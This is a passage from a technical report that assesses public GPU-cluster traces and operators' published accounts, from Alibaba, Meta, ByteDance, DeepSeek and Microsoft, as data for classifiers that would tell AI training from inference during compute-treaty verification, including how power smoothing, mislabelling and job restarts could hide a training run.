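A rough check suggests that the shares are measured in GPU-hours. High-priority jobs occupied 68% of the cluster's capacity and all jobs together occupied 93%, so low-priority jobs used about 27% of the occupied GPU time. Multiplying each job type's share by the fraction of that type that was low-priority, then adding the results, gives about 23%, which is fairly close. But the two figures would also be close if the shares counted jobs and jobs of both priorities used similar amounts of GPU time on average. So the 19.5% shouldn't be quoted as training's share of chip-hours, which is the figure compute accounting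 would need.

Online inference had a median compute utilisation of only 6%, measured as the activity of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its arithmetic. Generative services filled 94% of GPU memory but used 5% of the compute, while older kinds of model used 20% of the memory and 6% of the compute. Services running Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, had a median compute utilisation of 26%, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than the 5% for generative services.

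The low utilisation that makes online inference look easy to tell from training in these numbers partly reflects how the departments behave. They reserve extra chips for daily peaks, special events and failures of other machines. A company with too few chips and a long queue of paying customers would probably run its services much closer to capacity. A classifier that had learned from ASI that inference leaves chips mostly idle might flag that company's services as training.

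Departments requested many more GPUs during the day than late at night, for both online inference and training. GPU utilisation followed the same daily cycle only for online inference, because long training runs kept their GPUs busy around the clock.

Alibaba also tries to use the capacity that online services leave idle at night. Departments can lend out GPUs they have reserved, and the amount offered reached 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. Low-priority jobs, most of them offline inference, used about 90% of the time offered. A meter on the whole building would therefore probably record a flatter load than the online services alone produce, which is another reason not to treat a flat load as a sign of training.

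ASI also includes some of the modern serving arrangements missing from older traces. The average number of GPUs in services that separate prefill from decode rose from 1,041 to 3,841 over the six months, though the higher figure is still only about 2.5% of the cluster.

### The missing pre-training runs

The largest generative-AI job in ASI ran on over 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and used more than 800,000 GPU-hours. On exactly 2,000 GPUs, 800,000 GPU-hours would take almost 17 days. Li and colleagues don't say whether the job was training or inference.

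According to its paper, the ASI trace excludes the pre-training of the largest foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses), which usually takes place on dedicated clusters with the most advanced hardware. The trace therefore omits the jobs an inspector would look for under an agreement that limits large training runs. The training jobs it does contain are still useful. About 71% of the training involves generative models, and most of the rest involves recommendation models. The trace doesn't distinguish between different kinds of fine-tuning.

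A classifier could therefore do well on ASI's training class without ever being given data from a frontier pre-training run. Such a run may be easier to recognise than a small fine-tuning job, because it occupies more chips for longer and the copies of the model must exchange gradients at every step, but a test on ASI cannot confirm this extrapolation.

Acme fills part of this gap, but no job in it can be larger than a 2023 cluster of about 2,400 chips. *InfiniteHBD Trace* covers 348 days on a cluster that has thousands of GPUs and is linked to large-scale pre-training. It records only hardware faults, so it can help simulate realistic interruptions but not the signal between interruptions.

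### Fields analysed and fields released

Li and colleagues describe resource requests, run times, waiting times, priorities, job and model types, network layout, and the use of GPUs, processors and memory. They sampled each running task every 20 seconds and analysed each server's network traffic, but they report no power measurements.

The paper states that Alibaba has released a sanitised version of the trace as cluster-trace-gpu-v2026. But it doesn't list the released columns, so a field used in the analysis may not be public. For the 2020 trace, the platform took readings every 15 seconds, but the public files have lifetime averages. If Alibaba did the same with ASI, a builder could use the new files to study how many chips each type of job requests and for how long, but not how steadily it uses them.

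| | Alibaba 2020 | Acme | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or inference label | None | A type for each job, but no serving | Four main types in the analysis |
| Hardware readings | Averages for each instance | Every 15 seconds for each server, including power | Every 20 seconds for each task in the analysis |
| Link from job to machine | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Language-model pre-training | No known examples | Yes | Largest models excluded |

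The number of records can also change between analysis and release. Li and colleagues report 1.09 million jobs for Acme, while Shanghai AI Lab lists 880,740 in the public files, of which 470,497 used GPUs.

*TRACE artifact*, the published files of a study on detecting large training runs from data-centre telemetry, omits the records of a cloud provider's customer accounts. Its documentation explains that somebody could re-identify a customer from rare combinations of hardware, timing, network layout and cost, even after the obvious identifiers are removed. This is a problem for treaty verification because the jobs that would be most valuable as ground truth, such as runs on thousands of advanced chips for several weeks, are very rare and therefore likely to be the hardest to anonymise.

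### Labels that users supply

ASI's job types come from metadata that users in Alibaba departments provided. The paper describes no check on them, so the label "training" shows only that a user described the job as training.

A job type declared by the user is still better than no label. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "semantic gap" in existing schedulers, which work from surface-level metadata. Users know what they are running, and in ASI they seem to have had little reason to misreport it. A job's price depended on its priority, and the paper mentions no advantage from choosing one type over another.

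For the same reason, however, users may not have been very careful. An engineer might copy an old submission script, change the program and forget to change the type. If the script then runs every night for six months, that one mistake produces about 180 wrong labels. A builder who checks a random sample of jobs might conclude that errors are rare even though one kind of work is almost always mislabelled.

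Some work also has no obvious type. One user could submit a whole reinforcement-learning run as a single training job, including the answers that the model generates between weight updates. Another user could submit the generation separately and reasonably label it inference, since Li and colleagues count data generation as offline inference. The same computing would then appear as training in one record and inference in the other, even though both users labeled it honestly.

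Evaluation poses the same problem on a smaller scale. It is a separate type in Acme but part of offline inference in ASI, so anyone who combines the two datasets has to decide how to classify it.

The company kept these records for internal use, when no inspector was going to read them. Under an agreement, a government that wanted to hide a training run could submit it as offline inference. Honest labels from 2025 could still help build a classifier that catches this, but inspectors would have to check the labels on the inspected site's own records.

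### A simple rule and its hardest case

An inspector might use a simple rule that classifies a job as training if it uses many GPUs, runs for a long time and keeps them steadily busy. The paper reports size, duration and utilisation separately, so the rule's error rate on ASI can't be calculated. But these statistics indicate where the rule would probably work and where it would fail.

An inspector would have little trouble telling development sessions from training, because they use the chips least, even though they last the longest. Online inference is harder to distinguish, since its tasks run about as long as training tasks and a popular service can occupy many GPUs. The inspector would have to rely on utilisation, which works only if the services stay as idle as Alibaba's.

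The rule would miss most small training jobs. Across all job types, the median ASI job requested two GPUs and the mean was 11. This may not matter much, because an agreement with a high compute threshold would probably permit small jobs anyway.

A more serious problem is that a large run can look like several shorter ones. Suppose a pre-training run lasts 60 days, and a hardware failure stops it every three days and the engineers restart it as a new job each time. The scheduler has 20 records of three days each, and a rule that requires a job to last at least a week would miss all of them. The inspector could join consecutive records from the same user with the same number of GPUs, but this would also join unrelated jobs that happened to follow each other.

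Training isn't always steady either. Alibaba lets CPU-only jobs run on its GPU servers. Where these jobs used more CPU cores than the GPU jobs, the median utilisation of training was 10% lower and the 90th percentile 18% lower.

Offline inference is the hardest workload to tell from training. Suppose a department wants a language model to rewrite every product description in a huge catalogue. It runs 64 copies of the model on eight GPUs each, 512 in total, for ten days. Each copy starts a new batch as soon as it finishes the last one, so the GPUs stay busy throughout. The job record would show 512 GPUs, 240 hours and steady, high utilisation. A fine-tuning run on the same GPUs could produce the same record, and the rule would classify both as training.

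Offline inference is common. If the shares in ASI do measure GPU time, offline inference for generative models used about 21% of it, compared with roughly 15% for their online inference and 14% for their training. A rule that classified all offline inference as training would put the cluster's training share at 41% instead of 19.5%.

An inspector who assumed that the most advanced chips were used for training would often have been wrong. Low-priority jobs accounted for 69% of the GPU-hours on ASI's H800s, which are among its most advanced NVIDIA chips, and most low-priority work in the cluster was offline inference.

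In ASI, offline inference does differ from training in ways that a classifier could learn. Offline inference tasks were shorter, almost all of them ran at low priority, and their utilisation fell at weekends. But these differences depend a lot on how Alibaba schedules and prices jobs. Low-priority jobs are cheaper because a more important job can evict them, on average within 13 seconds. A company that owned enough chips might let the same work run for weeks without interruption.

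An operator trying to cheat could also imitate some of these patterns. Low priority would be easy to copy, and 5.9% of ASI's training already ran that way. Saving the weights often and restarting would make a long run look like a series of short tasks. Stopping every weekend would make a run take 40% longer, because it would compute only five days in seven. That is twice the slowdown that Scher and Thiergart used as an example of what a state might tolerate, so the weekend pattern may be the hardest of the three to fake. It is also the least useful, because many honest companies would run batch jobs through the weekend.

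The 64 copies in the catalogue example have no gradients to share, and servers that ran only training had the highest network traffic in ASI. But large models can also produce heavy traffic during inference, so an inspector would need to know which chips exchanged data, in what pattern and how often. Schedulers don't record that, although some researchers have published it for individual jobs. Alibaba Cloud's *alibaba lingjun dataset 2023* comes from a study of how training jobs compete for the network.

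## Communication and execution traces of individual jobs

The Lingjun dataset covers two weeks of August 2023 on a production cluster with more than 800 servers, where many customers trained models. Because it comes from a study of network traffic, one might expect it to contain traffic measurements. It actually consists of three tables about jobs and machines:

- job.csv describes each job: its name, ID, software framework (such as PyTorch), model (such as ResNet, GPT or Llama), start time and end time.
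- worker.csv describes each worker of each job, with the address of its server and its "resource usage", such as GPUs and CPUs.
- topo.csv has a row for each server and lists the switches above it at the three levels of the network.

Alibaba masked sensitive details such as user, cluster and tenant IDs. The documentation ends its field lists for the first two files with "etc.", so those files may have more columns. It is also unclear whether "resource usage" means how many GPUs a worker had or how busy they were. According to the documentation, Alibaba did not know the jobs' detailed settings, so anyone estimating how much the jobs computed and communicated has to rely on assumptions. The dataset therefore contains job descriptions and placements, not measured traffic over time.

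Production traces rarely include the type of model, let alone how much time each training step spends on the network and how much data it transfers, according to Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling*.

Knowing the type of model helps less than it might seem to, however, because a row in the job table with the model "GPT" could describe either GPT-3 or a much smaller version. *Crux* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the dataset, ran one of its tests on a "GPT" shrunk from GPT-3's 96 layers to 24, and from a width of 12,288 to 1,024. By a common estimate (12 × layers × width²), GPT-3 has about 174 billion parameters and the small version about 0.3 billion. At 16-bit precision, a full set of gradients would be 348 GB for GPT-3 and 0.6 GB for the small version.

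To simulate the cluster, Cao and colleagues filled in the missing values by timing models on real GPUs and calculating transfer times from the delay and bandwidth of each link. *EPIC* (2026), a later study of network design, took only the mix of job sizes from the Lingjun data and generated synthetic jobs to match it.

Crux, a program that decides which job's traffic goes first, measures real traffic, but the documentation of the public files mentions no such measurements. When a new job arrives, Crux gives it the highest priority so that other jobs don't slow it down, and monitors its GPUs and network cards for perhaps 30 seconds. A job's communication repeats with every training step, so Crux can find the length of a step with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. A verifier might use much the same method to look for the rhythm of training in network traffic.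 But Crux measures only training jobs, so its success doesn't show that inference lacks such a rhythm.

The placements also show which jobs may have shared network links. Cao and colleagues found that 36.3% of jobs were at risk of competing with another job for a link, either in the network or inside a server. When they ran a 64-GPU GPT job next to a smaller BERT job that used the same links, the GPT job's steps lengthened from 1.53 to 1.70 seconds. Yoo and colleagues measured larger effects between pairs of jobs on two servers, where steps took 33% longer on average and 114% longer in the worst case, but the servers' connection ran at only 5 gigabits a second, very slow for a training cluster. Even so, the timing of a job's steps depends partly on neighbouring jobs, and a switch in a shared cluster may carry several jobs' traffic patterns at once. A classifier fitted only to jobs running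 alone would have no examples of either effect.

### A year of faults at StepFun

The Chinese AI company StepFun published a production record that contains even less information about the workload. Its *InfiniteHBD Trace* covers 400 servers, picked at random from a larger cluster, for 348 days starting on 30 March 2024. Each event has four fields: an anonymous server ID, the time in days since the first event, whether a fault began or ended, and the type of fault. In the sample record, a GPU error on one server begins on day 8.6112 and ends on day 8.8896, about 6.7 hours later. The two entries would look the same whether the server had been training a model, serving one or doing nothing.

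The fault types don't help much in telling training from inference either. GPU failures make up 27% of the faults, unknown errors 25% and failed stress tests 17%. Only one category, "Training Task Troubleshooting", mentions training, and it accounts for 2.4%. Even a long, real record from the kind of site an agreement would cover can therefore lack the data needed to fit a classifier.

### Execution timelines and network captures

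An execution trace contains a workload signal. It is a timeline of each computation a chip performed and each exchange it had with other chips, usually with start times and durations in microseconds. A profiler, software that runs alongside the job on the same machine, records the trace. A network capture, by contrast, lists the packets that pass a point in the network, such as a switch, with their times, sizes, sources and destinations.

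*MLCommons Chakra* (Sridharan, Badea and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an execution trace with a chip that multiplies two matrices and then takes part in a 128 MB all-reduce with seven other chips. The trace names both operations, the size of the exchange and the eight chips involved. The traffic through a network switch would depend on where the chips are. If all eight are in one server, the data can travel over the server's internal links and never reach the switch. If four are in each of two servers and the software passes the data around a ring, each chip sends its neighbour 2 × 7/8 × 128 MB, or 224 MB, and this amount crosses the switch in each direction. The packets captured there would not carry the name "all-reduce", and the capture would not show the matrix multiplication.

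A timeline omits some of what a packet capture would contain, such as retransmitted packets and traffic from other jobs. Some profilers also don't identify exchanges properly. For a thesis on language-model training, Borzyk had to match the communication library's logs with separate recordings of the chip's activity, because existing tools lacked detail on individual exchanges.

An execution trace is very good evidence of what a job was doing, but it usually doesn't record what an outside inspector would measure. Someone building a classifier can feed the trace to a simulator or replay it by running the same operations on real chips with random numbers instead of the original data. They could record power or packets during a replay, but they would have to replay the computations as well as the exchanges between chips. When Sridharan and colleagues replayed only the exchanges from a training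 run on 32 H100 chips, the exchanges typically ran faster than in the original run because no computation was competing for memory.

### Training traces in the Chakra library

Chakra is a common format for execution traces, maintained by MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks. Each chip has its own trace, which lists computations, memory operations and data exchanges, and shows which operations each one had to wait for. The format leaves out the model's weights, the training data and the source code so that companies can share traces without giving away their models.

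Meta (2023), which started the Chakra project with the Georgia Institute of Technology, analysed traces from its own production jobs and reported that the working group was gathering traces from across the industry. The first public traces came instead from a Georgia Tech computing centre for students and researchers and from the manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise, in an open library announced in MLCommons' *Chakra comes of age* (2026). Sridharan and colleagues explain that large cloud companies are reluctant to share details of their models and often just send selected partners a spreadsheet of typical parameters under a non-disclosure agreement.

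The published traces record real training on H100 and H200 chips, but the researchers ran the jobs in order to record them. The jobs trained versions of GPT-3, Llama 3, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, and the largest used 128 GPUs. The labels are very reliable because the researchers chose the model, the software and how to split the work. The table below gives the number of exchanges per GPU in five of the runs, each on eight GPUs. In an all-gather, every chip collects the pieces that the others hold. In a reduce-scatter, the chips add up their numbers and each keeps part of the sum. Together, the two operations produce the same result as an all-reduce.

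| Model | How the work is split | Chip to chip | All-reduce | All-gather | Reduce-scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 5B | Within layers (tensor), and by position in the text | 0 | 514 | 18,816 | 12,416 |
| GPT-3 5B | Different layers on different chips (pipeline) | 136 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3 5B | Different data on each chip, with the weights divided up | 0 | 17 | 784 | 400 |
| Llama 3 70B | Within layers (tensor) | 0 | 16,897 | 0 | 0 |
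| Llama 3 70B | Tensor and pipeline combined | 130 | 2 | 12,416 | 8,320 |

All five are training, yet the number of all-reduces ranges from 2 to 16,897. A rule based on this count would mostly measure how engineers split the model. It would also misclassify inference services that use tensor parallelism as training.

Scher and Thiergart considered traffic between copies of a model a more promising sign, but the library has few examples of it. Only two of the language-model runs list ordinary data parallelism, each with two copies, while a frontier training run could have many more.

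The timing in the traces also depends on the hardware. When Sridharan and colleagues ran the same Mixtral training job on 32 GPUs with a quarter of the network bandwidth, one common type of exchange took 4.1 times as long. In their analysis, Chakra leaves out the idle time between operations, so anyone building a power curve from the traces would have to add that idle time back.

Chakra files can also come from programs that generate traces without running the model. One of them, LayerDAG, uses an AI model to produce artificial traces that behave like a company's real ones while hiding the details. Since recorded and generated traces share a format, a builder has to check the origin of each file before treating it as ground truth.

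Chakra originally recorded only training, but the working group has been extending it to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Sridharan and colleagues analysed a few inference traces, all at very small scale. In one, a GPU did the prefill for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and sent the KV cache to a second GPU for decode. The trace recorded a separate transfer for each of the model's 32 layers. Request logs omit this cache traffic, but a trace from two GPUs is little guide to how it would look on a cluster with thousands. Sridharan and colleagues say that the training traces are public but don't say the same of the inference traces. In *MLCommons Chakra*, the slides for the conference talk, Coutinho lists support for KV-cache operations as future work.

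### DeepSeek's three timelines

DeepSeek (2025) published timelines of training, prefill and decode from its own software, with settings close to those it used for its V3 and R1 models. The timelines let readers compare training with inference for nearly the same model, without the differences in company, software and model family that usually confound such comparisons.

| | Training | Prefill | Decode |
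|---|---|---|---|
| Work shown | One forward and one backward chunk, four mixture-of-experts layers each | Reading prompts | Generating answers |
| GPUs sharing the experts | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Text length | 4K tokens | 4K tokens | 4K tokens |
| Load per GPU | Not stated | 16K tokens | 128 requests |
| What overlaps | The forward and backward chunks | Two small batches | Two small batches |
| Artificial settings | Perfectly balanced experts, no pipeline traffic | Perfectly balanced experts | Perfectly balanced experts |

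Prefill is the easiest of the three to follow. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the chips compute attention, the step in which tokens draw on information from earlier ones. They then send the tokens to their experts and collect the results. Sending and collecting are each an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip may send something to every other. DeepSeek's software works on two small batches at once, so the chips can compute on one while the other's data is in transit.

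The forward half of the training timeline goes through the same steps. In the backward half, gradients travel between the same chips in the opposite direction. A scheduling method called DualPipe runs a forward chunk and a backward chunk together, so each computes while the other communicates. DeepSeek's *DualPipe* describes this overlap as complete. If the chips rarely stop computing to exchange data, the alternation between computation and communication, one of the expected signs of training, should be weaker in this part of the run.

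Decode also sends tokens to experts and back, but far fewer at a time. Each request normally adds one token per pass, so a GPU handles about 128 new tokens instead of 16K. The network hardware can move these without occupying the GPU's arithmetic units. Once those units finish their own calculations, they wait for the exchange to end. In prefill, the exchange occupies some of the arithmetic units while it runs. This difference might be visible in a chip's power draw, but it separates decode from prefill more clearly than inference from training.

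All three timelines therefore contain all-to-all exchanges overlapping with computation, so a classifier couldn't tell them apart by this pattern alone. The training timeline probably lacks more distinctive parts of training. To keep the recording simple, DeepSeek left out the pipeline traffic, which passes results between chips that hold different layers. A full training step also contains many pairs of chunks, and a recording of one pair presumably ends before the all-reduce of gradients and the weight update.

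DeepSeek artificially balanced the load across experts in both its training and inference timelines, which may have removed another clue for telling the two apart. In real use, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips with less work wait for the rest. Sridharan and colleagues report that training software such as NVIDIA's NeMo evens out the load by padding or dropping tokens, while inference has to process every token and so stays uneven. If this holds at scale, uneven traffic between chips could indicate inference. Their example is weak evidence, because it used only six tokens and two GPUs, and chance alone would make such a small sample uneven. The DeepSeek timelines can't test the idea, because the balance was perfect in both.

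There is also only one published timeline of each kind. A classifier could separate the three recordings perfectly by memorising that training used 64 GPUs and decode used 128, but that would not help it tell training from inference on another company's cluster. The timelines are more useful for checking a simulator, for example whether it correctly predicts how long each exchange takes while computation is running.

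MindStudio's *Forward Pass Kernel Traces* provides inference timelines from other hardware, the Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. It includes prefill and decode for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. A builder can identify these chips and perhaps obtain them, unlike the disguised chips in Alibaba's ASI trace. However, each file covers only one forward pass. In the DeepSeek-V3 decode file, the chip generates one token for one request, while DeepSeek's own recording has 128 requests per GPU.

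## Operators' published accounts of their own clusters

DeepSeek's timelines cover a few layers of a single pass through the model. The companies that run the largest clusters have measured thousands of chips over months, but they mostly report the results in engineering papers, as averages, distributions and a few selected plots, and rarely publish the underlying data.

These papers can still help someone building a classifier. They give plausible ranges for measurements such as how quickly a cluster's power rises and falls, and one well-documented case can disprove a rule that had seemed safe. But they can't replace labelled examples, because a classifier can't be tested on averages.

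### Traffic inside training clusters

Alibaba Cloud built a network called HPN specifically for training language models. It connects 15,000 GPUs in one unit. The talk summary *Alibaba HPN* says ordinary data-centre networks suit training badly because the traffic is different. General cloud computing produces millions of small flows (streams of data between two machines), each slower than, say, 10 gigabits a second. In language-model training, each server sends only a few flows, but they come in periodic bursts at speeds such as 400 gigabits a second.

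Alibaba compares training traffic with general cloud computing traffic, not with traffic from serving a large language model, so an inspector can't conclude from this comparison that a few fast, periodic flows mean training. The 2.12 GB cache in the earlier Kimi example would cross the network in about 42 milliseconds at 400 gigabits a second, so a service that moves caches between machines could also produce short bursts at full speed. Those bursts might be less regular than training bursts, but Alibaba's comparison doesn't show whether they are.

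Meta's account of its own training network shows that the number of flows is a poor guide for telling training from inference. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes training traffic as a few intense flows that switch on and off within milliseconds and can use a network card's full speed. Switches choose a path for each flow more or less at random, so several of these large flows can land on the same link and slow each other down. Meta therefore changed its software to spread each connection's messages over more flows, using a factor of 4 for recommendation models and 16 for language models. A rule that counts flows could give different answers before and after this change, even though the training was the same.

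Gangidi and colleagues also used Chakra to collect statistics from about 30,000 randomly selected training jobs in the last quarter of 2023. As in the public Chakra library, traffic varied a lot within training. In production at 128 GPUs, all-to-all exchanges, which recommendation models use heavily, took up 65.6 MB of buffer memory on each rack's switch, compared with 13 MB for all-reduces.

The sample excludes jobs on more than 128 GPUs, and therefore all of Meta's language-model jobs. Gangidi and colleagues argue that the smaller jobs are still informative, because a large job divides its GPUs into groups, and even a job on tens of thousands of GPUs has only hundreds in its largest exchange. That is a good reason to use the sample for designing a network, but a weaker one to use it for a classifier, which would monitor many such groups at once. An agreement would cover runs like Meta's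 training of a large version of Llama 3, which used 16,000 GPUs.

Each of Meta's training racks connects to two separate networks, so what a verifier could see of such a run depends on which one it monitors. The front-end network carries input data, logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the model), while the back-end network carries the exchanges between GPUs, including gradients. A monitor on only the front-end network would miss the gradients.

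Even on the back-end network, a monitor at the top tier of switches would record at most a small part of a run's traffic. *Meta's H100 clusters*, a researcher's notes that cite Meta's Llama 3 paper, reports seven times as much bandwidth below the second tier of switches as above it. Meta's scheduler also places jobs to reduce the traffic crossing the top tier. As with power readings, the monitor would also have to sample quickly, since an average over many seconds would hide bursts that last milliseconds.

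Inspectors may no longer be able to assume from the 2024 paper that all heavy traffic on Meta's back-end network is training. Meta built that network for distributed training, but Meta (2026) announced a new protocol for moving data between GPUs and said that both training and serving frontier models require fast, reliable networks.

### Irregular steps at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has reported on much larger jobs. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,079 language-model pre-training jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. About 110 of them used 5,000 or more. By default, ByteDance's software recorded a tenth of each job's training steps, including the start and end times of each forward or backward computation and each exchange between machines.

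Lin and colleagues looked for stragglers, workers that finish late and delay the others. They estimated how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed. By this measure, 42.5% of jobs were at least 10% slower than they could have been, and stragglers wasted 10.4% of all GPU time.

Faulty machines caused few of the delays. In many jobs, the last group of layers had too much work. Other jobs mixed long and short texts. The computing needed for attention grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, and chips with equal numbers of tokens finish at very different times. Python, the programming language that controls the jobs, also pauses occasionally to clear unused memory. These pauses can last hundreds of milliseconds and come at different times on different machines.

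Chips that finish a training step early wait for the late ones, so a cluster's power would probably fall in stages at the end of a step instead of all at once. The textbook description of training, in which thousands of chips start and stop together, is therefore too simple.

Stragglers also make the length of a step harder to predict. Jobs with uneven text lengths took 34% longer on average than they would have without stragglers. If such a job's steps should last 4 seconds according to the operator's declaration, they would take about 5.4 seconds on average. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme of matching signatures to declared workloads, a verifier who allowed no margin would reject many honest declarations.

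Step times within a job were quite stable. In jobs with significant delays, the median step slowed by the same factor as the whole job, and the slowdown at the 90th percentile was only 6% higher. A classifier that detects a steady rhythm, without assuming a particular step length, could therefore still work on many delayed jobs.

However, this evidence comes from jobs that ran relatively smoothly. Lin and colleagues discarded the 13.9% of recorded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times. They then dropped half of the rest, mostly because the recordings were corrupt, the job had too few steps or they couldn't work out how it had split its work. After a final check on the simulation's accuracy, 38.2% of the jobs remained, accounting for 56.4% of the GPU-hours. They would have excluded the earlier example of a 60-day run that restarts every three days if they counted its restarts as part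 of one job. Discarding such jobs makes sense in a study of slow workers, but a classifier would have to recognise them too.

The public files contain very little of this material. ByteDance Seed's *Artifact for Paper "Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis"* (2025) provides the analysis program and three sample traces, one from a job the researchers slowed down on purpose. A builder can use the study to estimate how much variation to expect across thousands of jobs, but can test a classifier on only three of them, using only operation timings.

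### Serving clusters and their spare power

Overhead gives operators a practical reason not to record inference in similar detail. *StriaTrace* (2026), which describes a diagnostic tool for live language-model services, calls the overhead of existing tracing tools prohibitive. The tool normally records only the main synchronisation points and the operations that determine how long a request takes, and it switches to detailed tracing when something goes wrong. This cuts the overhead by 97.8% compared with the alternatives. Engineers have used the tool to diagnose hundreds of problems with 19 different causes.

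The most detailed recordings this approach produces will be of faults. Someone building a classifier would mainly need recordings of ordinary hours, including busy ones, when inference is most likely to resemble training.

Microsoft published a direct comparison of power use in training and inference clusters in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024). To find out whether Azure could fit more servers into its existing buildings, the study measured headroom, the gap between the power available to a cluster and the most it draws. Headroom was about 3% in production training clusters and 21% in inference clusters.

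The difference comes mainly from timing. Inference servers can each come close to their maximum power, but they do so at different moments, so their combined draw stays below the sum of their peaks. In a large training job, the servers peak together. With the headroom that Patel and colleagues found, a row of 40 servers with a power budget of 240 kilowatts would draw at most about 233 kilowatts when training a model and about 190 when answering requests.

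A threshold set between those two numbers could fail if operators used the spare power in their inference clusters. Patel and colleagues looked for that headroom so that operators could use it. They propose a control system, POLCA, that would let an operator install 30% more servers in an inference cluster and slow some of them down when the total power draw gets too high. If the peak grew in proportion, the example row would reach 246 kilowatts, slightly over budget, and POLCA would have to slow some servers to bring it back within budget. The row's highest draw would then be close to that of a training row, and an inspector using the threshold would misclassify it.

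POLCA's results come from simulation. *TAPAS* (2025), by other researchers, continues in the same direction with a system that routes requests partly according to which machines have spare power and cooling. On production traces from a major cloud provider, the system lowered the peak power of a row by 23%, which would leave room for up to 40% more capacity. Operators can therefore partly control how close an inference cluster comes to its power limit.

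The detailed recordings in the POLCA study came from much less hardware than a production cluster. Patel and colleagues didn't have enough GPUs for full-scale training, so they fine-tuned models on a single server with eight A100 GPUs, for at least five minutes each. For inference, they sent a constant stream of requests to create the worst-case power draw. They then checked their conclusions against production clusters, where they read the total power of each row of racks every two seconds.

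The study also reflects how companies served models at the time. Its example of a large service is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model running on eight GPUs in one server. In DeepSeek's decode timeline, 128 GPUs share the experts of one model. Power use across that many chips serving one model may rise and fall together more than it did across Microsoft's separate servers, which would reduce the 21%.

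### Power swings that operators are removing

The best-known evidence that training has a visible rhythm is a single power curve in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. It shows the power used by a large training job on racks of H100 servers dropping whenever the GPUs stop computing to synchronise. Most of the variation falls between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. Choukse and colleagues don't state how many GPUs the job used or which model it was training.

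A builder can use this range to check whether a meter is fast enough. Readings taken every two seconds, as in the POLCA study, can't correctly show anything faster than 0.25 hertz, so they would miss almost the whole range. Capturing 3 hertz requires more than six readings a second.

The range of 0.2 to 3 hertz comes from one job, so it is not a reliable definition of training. Choukse and colleagues report that a GPU's power can drop once a second or once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. A classifier that looked only within that range could miss a run with a 20-second cycle, which has a frequency of 0.05 hertz.

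The size of the swing is uncertain too. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, puts the drop for an H100 at 80% and estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Those totals equal 700 and 140 watts per GPU, which leaves no power for processors, fans and other equipment. In the servers that Patel and colleagues used, GPUs accounted for about half of the power budget. If the other half stayed constant while the GPUs' power fell by 80%, total server power would fall by only 40%. A classifier that works from a building's power meter should therefore allow for much smaller percentage swings than the chips produce.

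Operators are also trying to eliminate the swings, which can damage power plants and destabilise the grid. As an example, Choukse and colleagues describe a limit that a utility might demand on oscillations between 0.1 and 20 hertz. That band contains the entire range in their published curve, so an operator who met the limit would remove the signal a classifier needs.

They consider three ways to do it:

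- Software can give the GPUs extra calculations whenever the real work pauses. A version called Firefly slowed training by less than 5%.
- NVIDIA's GB200 chips can keep their own power above a set minimum. In a simulation based on the published curve, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.
- Batteries in each rack can charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while they compute, which avoids wasting the energy.

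With the GB200 feature on, the chip's power can still vary by at least 20% of its rated value, so some of the rhythm might survive if an operator used nothing else. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining the feature with batteries.

At least one operator has gone beyond simulation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that runs dummy calculations on waiting GPUs and can draw up to 800 watts. On a region-wide training cluster, the software completely removed the pulses caused by training. A classifier built around the 2025 curve would probably miss training on that cluster, even though nobody there was trying to hide it.

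An inspector couldn't treat a missing rhythm in a cluster's power draw as evidence of cheating, since an honest operator may have to smooth its load to satisfy the local utility. A dishonest operator could give the same excuse, and smoothing would slow its work only a little. Firefly's slowdown is about 5%, while Scher and Thiergart thought a state might tolerate 20%.

Some of the signal may still be measurable closer to the chips. An EasyRider power supply spreads the change in grid power over tens of seconds, but power inside the rack still drops abruptly, and a probe on the chip's side of the supply could record that drop. Dummy calculations are harder to get around because they raise the chip's own power draw. The probe would then measure training and dummy work together, and a builder would need recordings of that mixture to know whether the two can still be told apart.

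The published curve isn't enough to estimate a classifier's error rate in any of these cases. Someone building a classifier could trace the curve from the page and test the classifier on it, but a classifier that misses half of all training runs would still have an even chance of getting this one right. The paper also has no curve from an inference cluster on the same kind of meter, so the builder couldn't count false alarms.

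Researchers outside the large companies have few alternatives to operators' published accounts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) cites a lack of real-world data on these power fluctuations and uses representative profiles instead. A plot in *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) has almost the same caption as the one by Choukse and colleagues, including the phrase "an at-scale training job on DGX-H100 racks", and may well show the same curve. Anyone collecting examples from the literature would need to check for such duplicates, or one job could be counted several times.

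### What operators choose to publish

Companies usually describe a system after it has worked. *HPN* (Qian, Zhai and Cao, 2025) reports that Alibaba's network had been in production for more than a year and had improved training performance by over 14.9%. Alibaba would be less likely to publish a conference paper about a network that performed badly and that it abandoned after a month, but a classifier might have to recognise training on a similar network.

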